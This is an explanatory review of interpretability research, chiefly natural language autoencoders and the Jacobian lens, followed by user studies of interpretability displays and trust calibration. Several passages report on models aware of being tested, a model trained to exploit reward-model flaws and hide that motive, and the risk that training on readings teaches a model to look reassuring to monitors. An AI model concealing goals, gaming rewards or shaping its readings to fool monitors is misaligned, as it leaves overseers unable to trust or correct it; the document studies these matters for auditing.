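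They also checked whether the measure changes when it should. Rewriting test questions as realistic requests lowered it or left it unchanged on all eleven sets they tried. On six sets of tests, it rose when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested and fell when they weakened that representation. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something about tests. On the blackmail test, however, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a plain reading did, because the 50 tokens it covered, out of several thousand, often did not include the passage where the model openly mentioned its suspicion.

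In a second experiment, an auditor had to find the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained the model to exploit flaws in the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal this. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

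That is a large relative gain, but auditors with the method still failed at least 85% of the time. When auditors could search the planted documents that the model had learned the motive from, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned the motive. The auditors and the grader were all AI agents, so the experiment doesn't show what a person could learn from reading the same descriptions.

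The most practical success came from investigating why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the user's message mentioned vodka, and long before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect and then find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

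### How a false description scores well

When Claude was writing a couplet about a rabbit and a carrot, one description of its activations wrongly described the text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case from a Qwen model. The text explained that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly included the fact that someone's "actual full name" was being given, but it supplied three wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

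Training does little to discourage invented details because they barely lower the score. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of an activation's squared length reflects the theme of the text, 25% the role of the latest word and 5% the particular name, each in its own direction. A description with the right theme and role but the wrong name loses 5% for missing the right name and another 5% for adding the wrong one, so it scores about 0.90. Leaving the name out would score 0.95. If the reconstructor has learned to ignore names because they are unreliable, the description with the wrong name will also score 0.95. Real NLAs score lower, at 0.6 to 0.8.

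A description can also add true information without increasing the reward. Lek and colleagues show that, with activations scaled to length 1 and the best possible reconstructor, the average squared distance for a description z is 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖, where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that fit the description. For example, if an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, the true statement that it points east or west rules out half the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the distance stays at 2 and the reward doesn't change.

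Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can carry enough information to pick out an activation while being wrong about it, much as "the man with the martini" can pick out a guest who is drinking water. The round trip from activation to description and back tests only whether the description picks out the right activation.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested this directly. They trained one NLA for a small Qwen model in the usual way. Before training another, they asked Claude to make every statement in the starting examples false. They then had a language model check the claims in the trained NLAs' descriptions against the text. The table also gives the figures they cite for the Opus 4.6 NLA, which come from a different judge and different texts.

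| NLA | Share of variance recovered | Claims judged true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, usual start | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, false start | 0.68 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 64% about themes, 28% about named entities, 24% about details |

The second NLA did almost as well at reconstruction with descriptions that were almost entirely false. The NLA with the lowest reconstruction score was by far the most truthful, so the score doesn't measure truth. False descriptions may have scored well partly because they usually quoted the latest word correctly, and that word matters a great deal for reconstruction. In one encouraging result, Zhang and Turner ended every starting example with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, and training removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space and carried no information.

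Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one claim at a time in a Qwen NLA's descriptions and measured whether reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of the specific claims, although the descriptions as a whole scored 0.84 on Dingeto's scale. The 2% figure is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

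False claims can also help reconstruction by serving as a private code between the two copies. In an artificial setting where Dingeto knew the contents of every activation, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording in all five standard training runs. A reconstructor trained separately relied on it much less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own NLAs by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores dropped only a little, which they take as evidence against such codes. Their test is good at catching codes in the phrasing, but it would probably miss codes made of false facts. If "Berkeley" had come to stand for any American university, for example, the French translation would still contain "Berkeley".

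### Reading for themes

Anthropic acknowledges the errors, and its researchers recommend reading the descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. They also recommend confirming a finding by an independent method before trusting it.

The figures for Opus 4.6 partly support the first rule. Claims about themes were true more than twice as often as claims about details, but about a third of the claims about themes were still wrong. Recurring claims were also more likely to be true than isolated ones. However, neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbalizer describes them all, so ten descriptions that mention a test are much weaker evidence than ten independent reports would be.

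A description can be useful despite its errors. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, Lek and colleagues found that over 75% of assertions were unsupported by the text or contradicted it. But given only the descriptions, another language model could pick the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. The descriptions preserve the gist, as the rule predicts, but anyone could get the gist by reading the text.

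All these error rates are for claims about the text, because those are the only claims researchers can check. The error rate is unknown for claims about what the model is doing with the text, which are the ones that matter for safety.

### Corroborating a description

The second rule worked well in the published cases. In one, Opus 4.6 reported 491 as the answer to a sum although a rigged calculator had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this. Anyone can read such a description, but confirming it this way takes an attribution graph, the training data or an intervention on the model, all of which need a specialist with access to the model. The evidence is still as hard to read as before.

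It is also unclear how much the descriptions add to what a careful reader could have guessed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd behaviours from ordinary use and tested their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30, so the names had caused the errors.

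Karvonen and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcripts and asked it to predict which edits would change the behaviour. Access to an NLA did not improve its predictions, nor did access to a sparse autoencoder or a third tool that answers questions about activations. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. An explicit statement of the cause appeared for 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also reviewed four case studies from the original NLA paper, including the Russian answers, and found that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour.

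Three of the four researchers on this study also worked on the original NLA paper, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the result. The team suggests that the audit of the model with the hidden motive came out differently because an implanted motive stands out in a description when nothing in the prompt accounts for it, whereas the cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt already. The study covered only behaviours whose causes can be found by editing the prompt, and it did not let the tools alter anything inside the model. NLAs might be more useful for detecting a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested, but nobody can check the answer in that case.

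Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide the best evidence that descriptions can add useful information. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's native language, age group or historical period. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The activations evidently held information that the model could not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either the descriptions or the text, so someone auditing a small model could ask a larger one instead, but auditors of the most capable models don't have that option.

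### Attempts to make the descriptions truer

More training of the same kind does not reliably fix this. Bazzani and Mossing found that every ability they measured improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving but some abilities got worse, including the ability to reveal how the model had solved a mathematics problem. Lek and colleagues found that in three open models, unsupported claims and badly written sentences increased along with the reconstruction score. In Claude, by contrast, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

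Rewarding true claims directly works better, though it can make descriptions vague. One of Bazzani and Mossing's test passages advertised a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. An NLA rewarded for accuracy throughout training described an academic event involving Korean language or culture in a "likely university setting", which is true but much less specific. Bazzani and Mossing recommend applying the reward only for the last 50 training steps, which reduced false claims with little loss of detail.

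Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction task so that a description such as "east or west" earns credit for narrowing down the range of possible activations. This kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of false claims. The task still doesn't reward truth directly, and they acknowledge that unsupported wording can earn credit. Dingeto proposes training the target model itself to keep chosen facts in a form that a simple detector can read, so that auditors can check a description against the detector's reading. This works only for facts chosen in advance.

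### What readable text costs

To describe one activation, an NLA generates about 500 tokens using a model as large as the one under study. Describing every token of a 300-token reply at a single layer therefore takes 150,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose where to look. Training also takes a lot of compute. The NLA for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half to train on sixteen high-end graphics processors, not counting the initial examples. Bazzani and Mossing reduce the compute needed for reading by averaging many activations and describing them together, but this loses anything that is present at only one token.

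Once its tables exist, the Jacobian lens needs only a multiplication for each activation. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* found that monitoring a short list of words adds almost no computation to generating text. The lens is therefore a better candidate than an NLA for watching a model continuously. An NLA could then examine the passages that look suspicious.

It is also easier to read too much into the NLA's output than into a list of words. A reader who sees "blackmail" in a list has to consider whether the model might be planning blackmail, expecting it or just reading about it. A sentence gives one interpretation, even when the activation doesn't determine which is right. A separate model, the verbalizer, wrote "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", though it sounds like a confession from the model being studied. The verbalizer learned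 its style from Claude's guesses about what a language model might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the request for those guesses "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces biases they have not studied carefully. The verbalizer also writes fluently about any activation it receives, so readers don't see the usual signs of a poor reading, such as gibberish in a cell.

Developers could make both methods less trustworthy by training models to produce reassuring readings. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the NLA paper, warns that this would teach a model to satisfy the reader. Training can change what appears. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the Jacobian lens during such tasks, and the model behaved dishonestly less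 often. The researchers could confirm that the behaviour had improved along with the words because they measured it separately. If a developer rewarded the words themselves, the words could improve without any change in behaviour.

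## What experiments with non-specialists have found

Few researchers have tested whether non-specialists can learn from plain-language readings or act on them. Most evaluations of interpretability tools recruit people who already know the field. *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for exploring the features of sparse autoencoders, had 12 testers, all computer science students who had taken part in research on language models. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which replaces free-text feature labels with a small formal language, recruited 24 AI experts. Those choices make sense for tools meant for researchers, but the results don't show whether the tools would help anyone else.

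These studies are also demanding for participants. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image models, 21 people tried to work out what a neuron responds to from five example images. The researchers used only two neurons because even those took 25 minutes on average, and they still had to discard five people's answers as missing or too vague. At that pace, one person would need about 3,400 hours to get through an autoencoder with 16,384 features.

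*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application intended for a wider audience, including policymakers. It displays several analyses of a model with 7 billion learned numbers, and a second AI model explains each display in plain language. Eidt and Feldhus tested the application on 18 computer science undergraduates, who answered nine multiple-choice questions. Students new to language models got 95% right and the most experienced got everything right, so Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the written explanations made the analyses easier for beginners to understand.

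The test could hardly have produced a different result, because nobody used the displays without the explanations and beginners scored 95%, which left little room for experience to raise scores. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which is not statistically significant, but with 18 people the true value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The interviews are more informative. The main circuit graph overwhelmed users, heatmaps confused them, and they often relied on the facilitator for context, as the philosophy students had relied on their notebook.

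### Patching by drag and drop

Lincroft and colleagues went on from their workshop to a controlled study with people who had no AI training. Their interface, PatchLens, reduces activation patching to one gesture:

1. The learner types two prompts, such as the ones about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. PatchLens draws a grid for each, with a row for every token and a column for every layer.
2. Clicking a cell opens a list of the ten tokens that the logit lens ranks highest there.
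3. The learner drags that cell from the first grid onto a cell in the same layer of the second, and a remote server runs the patch.
4. A third grid appears below the other two. The inserted cell is blue, the cells that changed as a result are purple, and the cells that the patch did not reach are pink. The last cell of the last row holds the new answer.

Unlike the usual line plots, the colours show how far the change spreads through the grid. In the study, a nine-unit tutorial led people through the tool with 18 ready-made prompts, and each unit also suggested an idea for a prompt learners could write themselves.

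The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They accepted only people with no formal background in AI and at least a moderate interest in it. Of the 61 whose data they analysed, 52 used generative AI at least several times a week. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of two tools. The session took about an hour.

The comparison tool, *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), runs GPT-2, a small, old model, in the user's browser. An animated diagram follows the tokens through each part of the network, and sliders control how randomly the model chooses the next token. The tool has had more than 490,000 users, so PatchLens had a strong competitor. However, Transformer Explainer shows what such a model consists of, while PatchLens shows how one prediction develops and lets the user interfere with it.

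| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of knowledge questions right, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Distinct prompts beyond the tool's own examples | 211 | 27 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

### Which tool taught more

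PatchLens users got 1.22 fewer knowledge questions right on average, with a 95% interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. PatchLens may therefore have been clearly worse or about as good, but almost certainly not much better. The study had enough people to reliably detect a difference of 2.2 questions, which is larger than the one observed.

Some of the gap may have causes other than teaching. The Transformer Explainer group was more interested in learning about AI at the start. In one question, three of the four answers, including the right one, mentioned the model's "weights", a word that Transformer Explainer uses and the PatchLens tutorial does not. Without that question, the gap shrinks to 0.91 out of 12. Including the six people whom Lincroft and colleagues had excluded shrinks it to 0.54 out of 13. Four of the six had resubmitted the entry survey with different answers about their AI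 background until they qualified. The Transformer Explainer group scored higher in every version of the analysis.

Participants took the test only after using the tools, so the study cannot show that either group learned anything. Both groups scored far above the roughly 3.25 out of 13 expected from guessing, but frequent chatbot users may have already known some of the answers.

A bigger limitation for this report is that the questions didn't cover what a lens reading or a patch establishes. They had to be answerable from either tool, so they covered general facts, such as that a model writes one token at a time, or that "I am 99% sure" is generated text like the rest of the sentence. A participant could have dragged "Tower" onto "um", watched "Rome" turn into "Paris" and drawn the wrong conclusion without losing a point. At least one participant spent a long time on the patch and was still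 unsure whether they had managed it.

### Evidence from simpler explainers

There is better evidence that an interactive display can teach people how language models work in general. Cho and colleagues evaluated one such display, Transformer Explainer, in a study presented at the CHI conference in April 2026. They split 90 people who knew little about generative AI into three groups of 30, and gave each group up to 45 minutes to study the tool, a widely read blog post or a popular video. On a seven-question quiz, users of the tool got 73.3% right, significantly more than either other group.

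The result is weaker than it looks. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage for their tool. Two-sided tests would roughly double the reported p-values of 0.021, to about 0.04. The researchers also dropped 38 of the original 128 participants for failing simple questions about the material, rushing the quiz or spending too little time studying. The result therefore applies to people who study the material carefully, which many members of the public would not do.

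The pattern across questions makes the advantage more believable. Compared with blog readers, users of the tool did especially well on how a model picks the next token from its probabilities, which they could explore with the sliders. They did comparatively badly on the feed-forward network, the one topic for which the tool had no interactive display. But each comparison is based on a single question.

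A much larger study, *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025), found less. It compared interactive web tutorials with PDF versions of the same material and with no tutorial. Its 605 participants were spread over four topics, so each group had only about 50 people. The tutorial on language models hides a word in a sentence and lists what a model would put there. The list changes as users edit the rest of the sentence, but they don't see what happens inside the model.

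Before and after, participants read real-world scenarios, such as a recruiting tool that ranks applicants, and had to identify the main problem and choose remedies. People who used interactive tutorials improved on fairness, diversity and the assumptions built into datasets, but performance on language models declined somewhat in all three groups.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to grasp because they are probabilistic and less intuitive. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that the problem may be what the tutorial displayed, and that showing the model's internal state might help. Neither suggestion explains why people who saw no tutorial also did worse. The most likely reason is that the second set of scenarios about language models was harder than the first. If so, the decline is not evidence that language models are especially hard to teach.

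The improvements on the other topics call for the same caution, because some people with no tutorial also improved. On the dataset topic, the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.58 in the group with no tutorial and from 0.53 to 0.67 in the interactive group. Across all topics, after adjustment for earlier scores, the PDF readers finished 0.01 below the interactive group and the people with no tutorial 0.04 below, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither difference was significant. The interactive group scored 0.14 higher than the people with no tutorial on scenarios about topics it had not studied, but its lead over the PDF readers there was not significant. Some teaching was therefore probably better than none, but the study gives little reason to prefer the interactive format.

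### Feeling that one understands

In all three of these studies, people's sense of how well they understood the material was a poor guide to differences in their scores. After the quiz in the PatchLens study, participants rated how well they could explain each of nine topics. If a rating of 1 counts as 0% and a rating of 5 as 100%, PatchLens users rated themselves above their measured accuracy on six topics, and Transformer Explainer users did so on only one.

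This seems to be only weak evidence that seeing a model's internals makes people overconfident. There is no basis for equating a rating of 3 out of 5 with answering half the questions correctly. The two groups also rated themselves almost the same, so the contrast comes mainly from the difference in their scores, which was inconclusive. People who rated themselves higher overall did tend to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52 in the two groups, so the ratings carried some information. But fifteen of the 61 people gave every topic the same rating, and the study cannot show whether people knew which topics they had understood.

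The other two studies give clearer examples. In the Cho and colleagues study, people who watched the video reported understanding about as much as users of the interactive tool but scored significantly lower on the quiz. One viewer rated their own understanding 4 out of 5 but admitted that they couldn't remember the details once the quiz began. In the Zhao and colleagues study, people who used the language-model tutorial rated their own AI literacy at 3.56 out of 5 beforehand and 3.77 afterwards, although theirs was one of the groups whose performance slipped. Readers of the PDF gained nearly as much confidence. An explainer's popularity, or its users' reports that everything became clear, is therefore weak evidence that they learned from it.

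### Asking their own questions

The two groups in the PatchLens study differed most in what they did during the session. Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Nine Transformer Explainer users ran nothing, and nearly everything the others ran was the tool's opening sentence with something added to the end.

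It is hard to tell how much of this comes from seeing the model's internals. PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial repeatedly suggests writing one, while Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already on the screen. Adding the same suggestions to Transformer Explainer might close much of the gap. Cho and colleagues found that their users were enthusiastic about entering their own text, which ranked among the tool's most useful features, yet oddly, almost none of the users in the later study wrote a prompt from scratch. People may like having the option more than they use it, or the instructions in the two studies may have differed enough to affect the results.

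Participants showed both curiosity and imitation in their prompts. One tutorial unit demonstrates that a model has access only to what is in its prompt, using a sentence about a favourite colour that the user supposedly mentioned earlier. One participant changed this to a question about a mother's name, supposedly given the day before. Fourteen people built arithmetic patterns like those in another unit, and one applied the idea to language, telling the model that cats are made of small mice and asking what dogs are made of. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that people borrowed the form of a question and supplied their own content, and that the forms a tutorial teaches will shape what its users explore later.

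Most of the examples described could be tried in any text-completion window. For example, a person who wants to know whether the model remembers an earlier conversation can find out from its answer, without looking at the model's layers. Writing a prompt is a sign of engagement, but it does not show that people were investigating the model's internals.

PatchLens users also found their session less mentally demanding. The median ratings were close, at 7 and 8 out of 10, but ten of the 32 PatchLens users gave a rating below 7, compared with two of the 29 other participants. The groups did not clearly differ on the other three measures of experience. Both tools had poor usability, with PatchLens scoring 59.1 on a standard 100-point questionnaire where 68 is the usual benchmark for acceptable.

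When asked what had confused them or needed improvement, about a third of PatchLens users mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with a tenth of Transformer Explainer users. Among Transformer Explainer users, 45% mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge, compared with 9% of PatchLens users. PatchLens teaches hardly any technical vocabulary beyond the word "token", which may be why its users seldom complained about the subject matter. Problems with an interface are usually easier to fix than gaps in users' background knowledge. The percentages are rough, because the two researchers who classified the comments often disagreed until they had discussed them.

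### Showing users what a chatbot assumes about them

Non-specialists might want to know what a chatbot has inferred about them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a display next to an ordinary chat window that showed what the open model Llama 2 Chat 13B had inferred about the user's age, gender, education and social class. The display gave these inferences as percentages and updated them as the conversation went on.

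The percentages came from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. A probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(x · θ)

where x is the activation, θ is the list of weights and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For training, the researchers needed conversations with users of known age, gender and so on. They had none, so they asked AI models to play such users, and produced 13,900 invented conversations. To take a reading, they appended a sentence beginning "I think the gender of this user is" (or the age, and so on) and applied the probe to the activation at its last token.

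Users could also change what the display showed. If they pinned gender to "male", the system pushed the model's activations in that direction by adding a fixed pattern at ten layers, and the chatbot rewrote its answer. In one test by the researchers, the chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After they set the user's social class to low, it said there were no direct flights.

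Nineteen people tried the chatbot first as a plain chat window, then with the display, and then with the display and the controls. After six turns of conversation, the readings of age, gender and education matched what people reported about themselves 78% of the time. Over all turns, the readings were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Even a reading that was wrong about the person could accurately reflect how the model was treating them. For example, one man saw himself classed as female, and the chatbot was recommending dresses to him.

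Nearly half the participants in Chen and colleagues' study found biased answers. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and got eight days after setting social class to low. Three noticed more detailed answers when they set gender to male. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had inferred their characteristics, and finding biases often reduced that trust. Chen and colleagues had not expected some of these biases, which is a reasonable argument for letting outsiders experiment.

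The findings have clear limits. Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, nine held doctorates, and most came from science or technology. The study had no separate control group, and many of the results come from what people said while using the system. The system's controls also force the model into a state that an ordinary conversation may never produce. The model cut two days from the Maldives itinerary when someone pushed its activations towards "low", but this doesn't show that it would do the same for a poorer user who typed the same request.

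### Scoring a chatbot's personality before it speaks

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, extended the idea to people who design chatbots of their own. Millions of people do this on platforms such as Character.AI by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions that give a chatbot its character. The three researchers, at the MIT Media Lab, wanted to warn these users about unwanted traits before the first conversation. They used persona vectors, which need less data than probes and no training of a classifier. To build one for empathy in the small open model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they proceeded as follows:

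1. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote five pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for compassion and the other for detachment. It also wrote 40 situations to respond to, such as a close friend losing a job.
2. The Llama model responded to every situation under every instruction, which gave 400 answers.
3. A third model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the empathy in each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers kept the compassionate answers that scored above 50 and the detached ones that scored below 50.
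4. They averaged the activations over all the kept answers of each kind and subtracted the detached average from the compassionate one. The difference is the persona vector.

The vector is a direction inside the model that leads from detached answers towards compassionate ones. To score a user's system prompt, the software takes the activation a at the prompt's last token and measures how far it reaches in the direction of the persona vector b:

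s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

where a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up, and ‖b‖ is the length of b. With lists of only two numbers, suppose that b is (3, 4), which has length 5. A prompt with activation (2, 1) scores (6 + 4)/5 = 2, and one with activation (−1, −0.5) scores (−3 − 2)/5 = −1. Raw scores vary in size from trait to trait, so the researchers divided each positive score by the highest one they could get from prompts written to be as extreme as possible, and treated negative scores in the same way. If the most empathetic prompt scored 4, a score of 2 would appear as 50% empathetic.

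They built eight such scales. Five covered traits people might want to adjust, such as humour and formality, and three covered risks: toxicity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up).

To check the scales, they had Claude Haiku write prompts for each trait at five levels, and measured how closely the scores followed the levels. For empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity, the requested level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in scores. For sycophancy and encouragement it accounted for a little over half, and for hallucination only 34%. Two of the three safety scales were therefore among the less reliable ones. The check also compared the scores only with the requested levels, and a chatbot does not always follow its prompt.

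### Wrong about the chatbot, or wrong about the score

Karny and colleagues had 80 people, recruited through Prolific, each design a chatbot to support someone through difficult times. Before seeing any scores, participants predicted where their chatbot would fall on each trait scale. The researchers treated the two ends of each scale, such as "funny" and "serious", as separate traits and left out "toxic", which no prompt had activated. The average prediction differed significantly from the score on 11 of the remaining 15 traits. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and factual, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated.

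The researchers take this as evidence that users cannot reliably anticipate how a chatbot will behave. But they compared users' expectations with the model's internal score at the end of the prompt, and nobody rated how the 80 chatbots then behaved. A user who correctly expected a factual chatbot would be counted as wrong if the score was inaccurate, and the scores for "factual" come from the hallucination scale, the weakest of the eight.

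The units may not match either. A participant might rate a warm chatbot 9 out of 10, which converts to 0.8. If the prompt was half as extreme as the most extreme one Claude Haiku could write, the score would be 0.5. The participant would then appear to have overestimated, even though both figures might describe the chatbot fairly. The researchers suspect that converting the ratings made predictions look more extreme. The 11 errors also overlap, since a person who expects too much humour will usually expect too little seriousness.

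People knew which way their prompts pushed the chatbots. Their predictions correlated with the scores on all 15 traits (0.68 for empathy). The predictions and scores broadly matched on which chatbots were warmer but differed on how warm they were, and the study cannot show which was closer to the chatbots' real behaviour.

### A popular display that changed little

After making their predictions, 42 participants saw their chatbot's scores as a circular chart, with longer segments for stronger traits. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone then had ten minutes to chat with the chatbot and could revise the prompt at any point.

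People liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05, but it made no measurable difference to what they built. Both groups wrote about 1.6 versions of their prompt on average, sent similar numbers of messages, built chatbots that scored similarly on every trait, and were equally satisfied with the result.

The chart did not make people more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. It is unknown whether the chart improved their predictions, because they predicted the traits only once, before seeing it.

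The groups differed afterwards on only one outcome, trust, which averaged 5.60 out of 7 among those who saw the chart and 5.13 among those who didn't. Karny and colleagues write that the chart increased trust. However, the group that saw it had reported somewhat more trust to begin with, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.437). The difference afterwards may largely reflect who happened to be in which group. Even if the chart did raise trust, there was no sign that the chatbots had become more trustworthy.

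The researchers offer some reasons why the chart had so little effect. Most sensible prompts for a supportive chatbot work well enough, so there may have been little to correct, and ten minutes is a short time to learn an unfamiliar chart. They propose harder tests, in which users must avoid a particular dangerous trait or repair a chatbot that already has one. At least one participant had a real problem to solve. This person had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot gave them little weight, and then received false information from the chatbot. The chart's warning may have been correct, but a single case on a weak scale could easily be luck.

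People using the 2024 dashboard uncovered problems, while people using the chart changed nothing. One plausible reason is that the dashboard's users could alter the model's internal state and immediately compare the answers before and after, whereas the chart's users could only look at it and rewrite their prompts. Another is that the dashboard's users were mostly researchers and students, who are used to trying variations. No experiment has separated these explanations by giving the same people a display with controls and a display without them.

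All these studies also ended with the session or soon after it, so they offer no evidence on whether people use chatbots differently after seeing inside one. Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting results from lessons that did not involve a model's internals. A two-hour workshop made students better at judging a chatbot's answers, while a shorter lesson on how chatbots work and fail did not stop people from accepting wrong advice and led them to ignore more correct advice.

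## Whether an explanation improves judgement or only raises trust

People who saw a chart of their chatbot's traits liked the chart and afterwards reported more trust than people who had not seen it, but the two groups built much the same chatbots. Research on other kinds of explanation has repeatedly found that an explanation can make people feel informed and more willing to rely on a system without helping them notice when the system is wrong.

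### Trust, and trust in the right places

Practical understanding of a model is the ability to predict what it will do in a new case or to notice when it has gone wrong. The feeling of understanding is a person's impression that they have this ability. Trust is a willingness to depend on the model. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025), which develops a trust questionnaire, describes users who trust a model as accepting vulnerability, for example by disclosing personal information or following automated decisions. Calibrated trust means relying on a model more where it is right and less where it is wrong. To measure it, a researcher has to know which answers were right and what people did with them, so a rating scale alone is not enough.

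Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. Users accept 80% of its answers regardless of quality, including 24 wrong ones. If the chatbot adds an explanation to every answer, users feel better informed and accept 90% of right and wrong answers alike, so they now accept 27 wrong ones. In the last row of the table, the explanation improves users' judgement, and they accept 90% of the right answers but only half of the wrong ones.

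| Explanation | Right answers accepted, out of 70 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 30 | Correct decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 24 | 62 |
| Raises acceptance of everything | 63 | 27 | 66 |
| Helps users tell right from wrong | 63 | 15 | 78 |

A correct decision here means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The merely persuasive explanation raises the number of correct decisions from 62 to 66, but only because this chatbot is usually right. Users who accepted everything without reading it would make 70 correct decisions. With the explanation, users accept seven more right answers and three more wrong ones. They are worse off if accepting a wrong answer does more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it often would in medicine or law.

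A better measure of judgement is the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. This gap is zero in the first two rows and 40 percentage points in the third.

### Maps that barely depended on the model

An explanation can't calibrate anyone's trust unless it reflects what the model computes. In the 2010s, researchers developed many ways of drawing saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several of these methods in two ways:

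1. They replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and compared the maps before and after.
2. They shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a network to memorise the nonsense, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests. Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. But Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same map no matter how much of the network the researchers had scrambled. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

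Another method, integrated gradients, showed how poorly people judge these maps by eye. The outline of a bird was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the map gives each pixel a positive or negative score, and the ranking of those scores lost all correlation with the original ranking almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Later work has cast doubt on some of these verdicts. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that other researchers argued the results depend on the images used, and that Guided BackProp passed their version of the test, which combined several objects in one image. The 2018 list of failed methods is therefore less certain than the broader finding that a map can look sensible for reasons unrelated to what the model learned.

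### Experts and lay readers misread the display

Readers can misunderstand even a faithful explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave eleven data scientists a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They also gave each participant one of two popular tools that chart how much each input contributes to a prediction, with a printed tutorial. The researchers had planted flaws in the data, such as setting the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions spike at that age.

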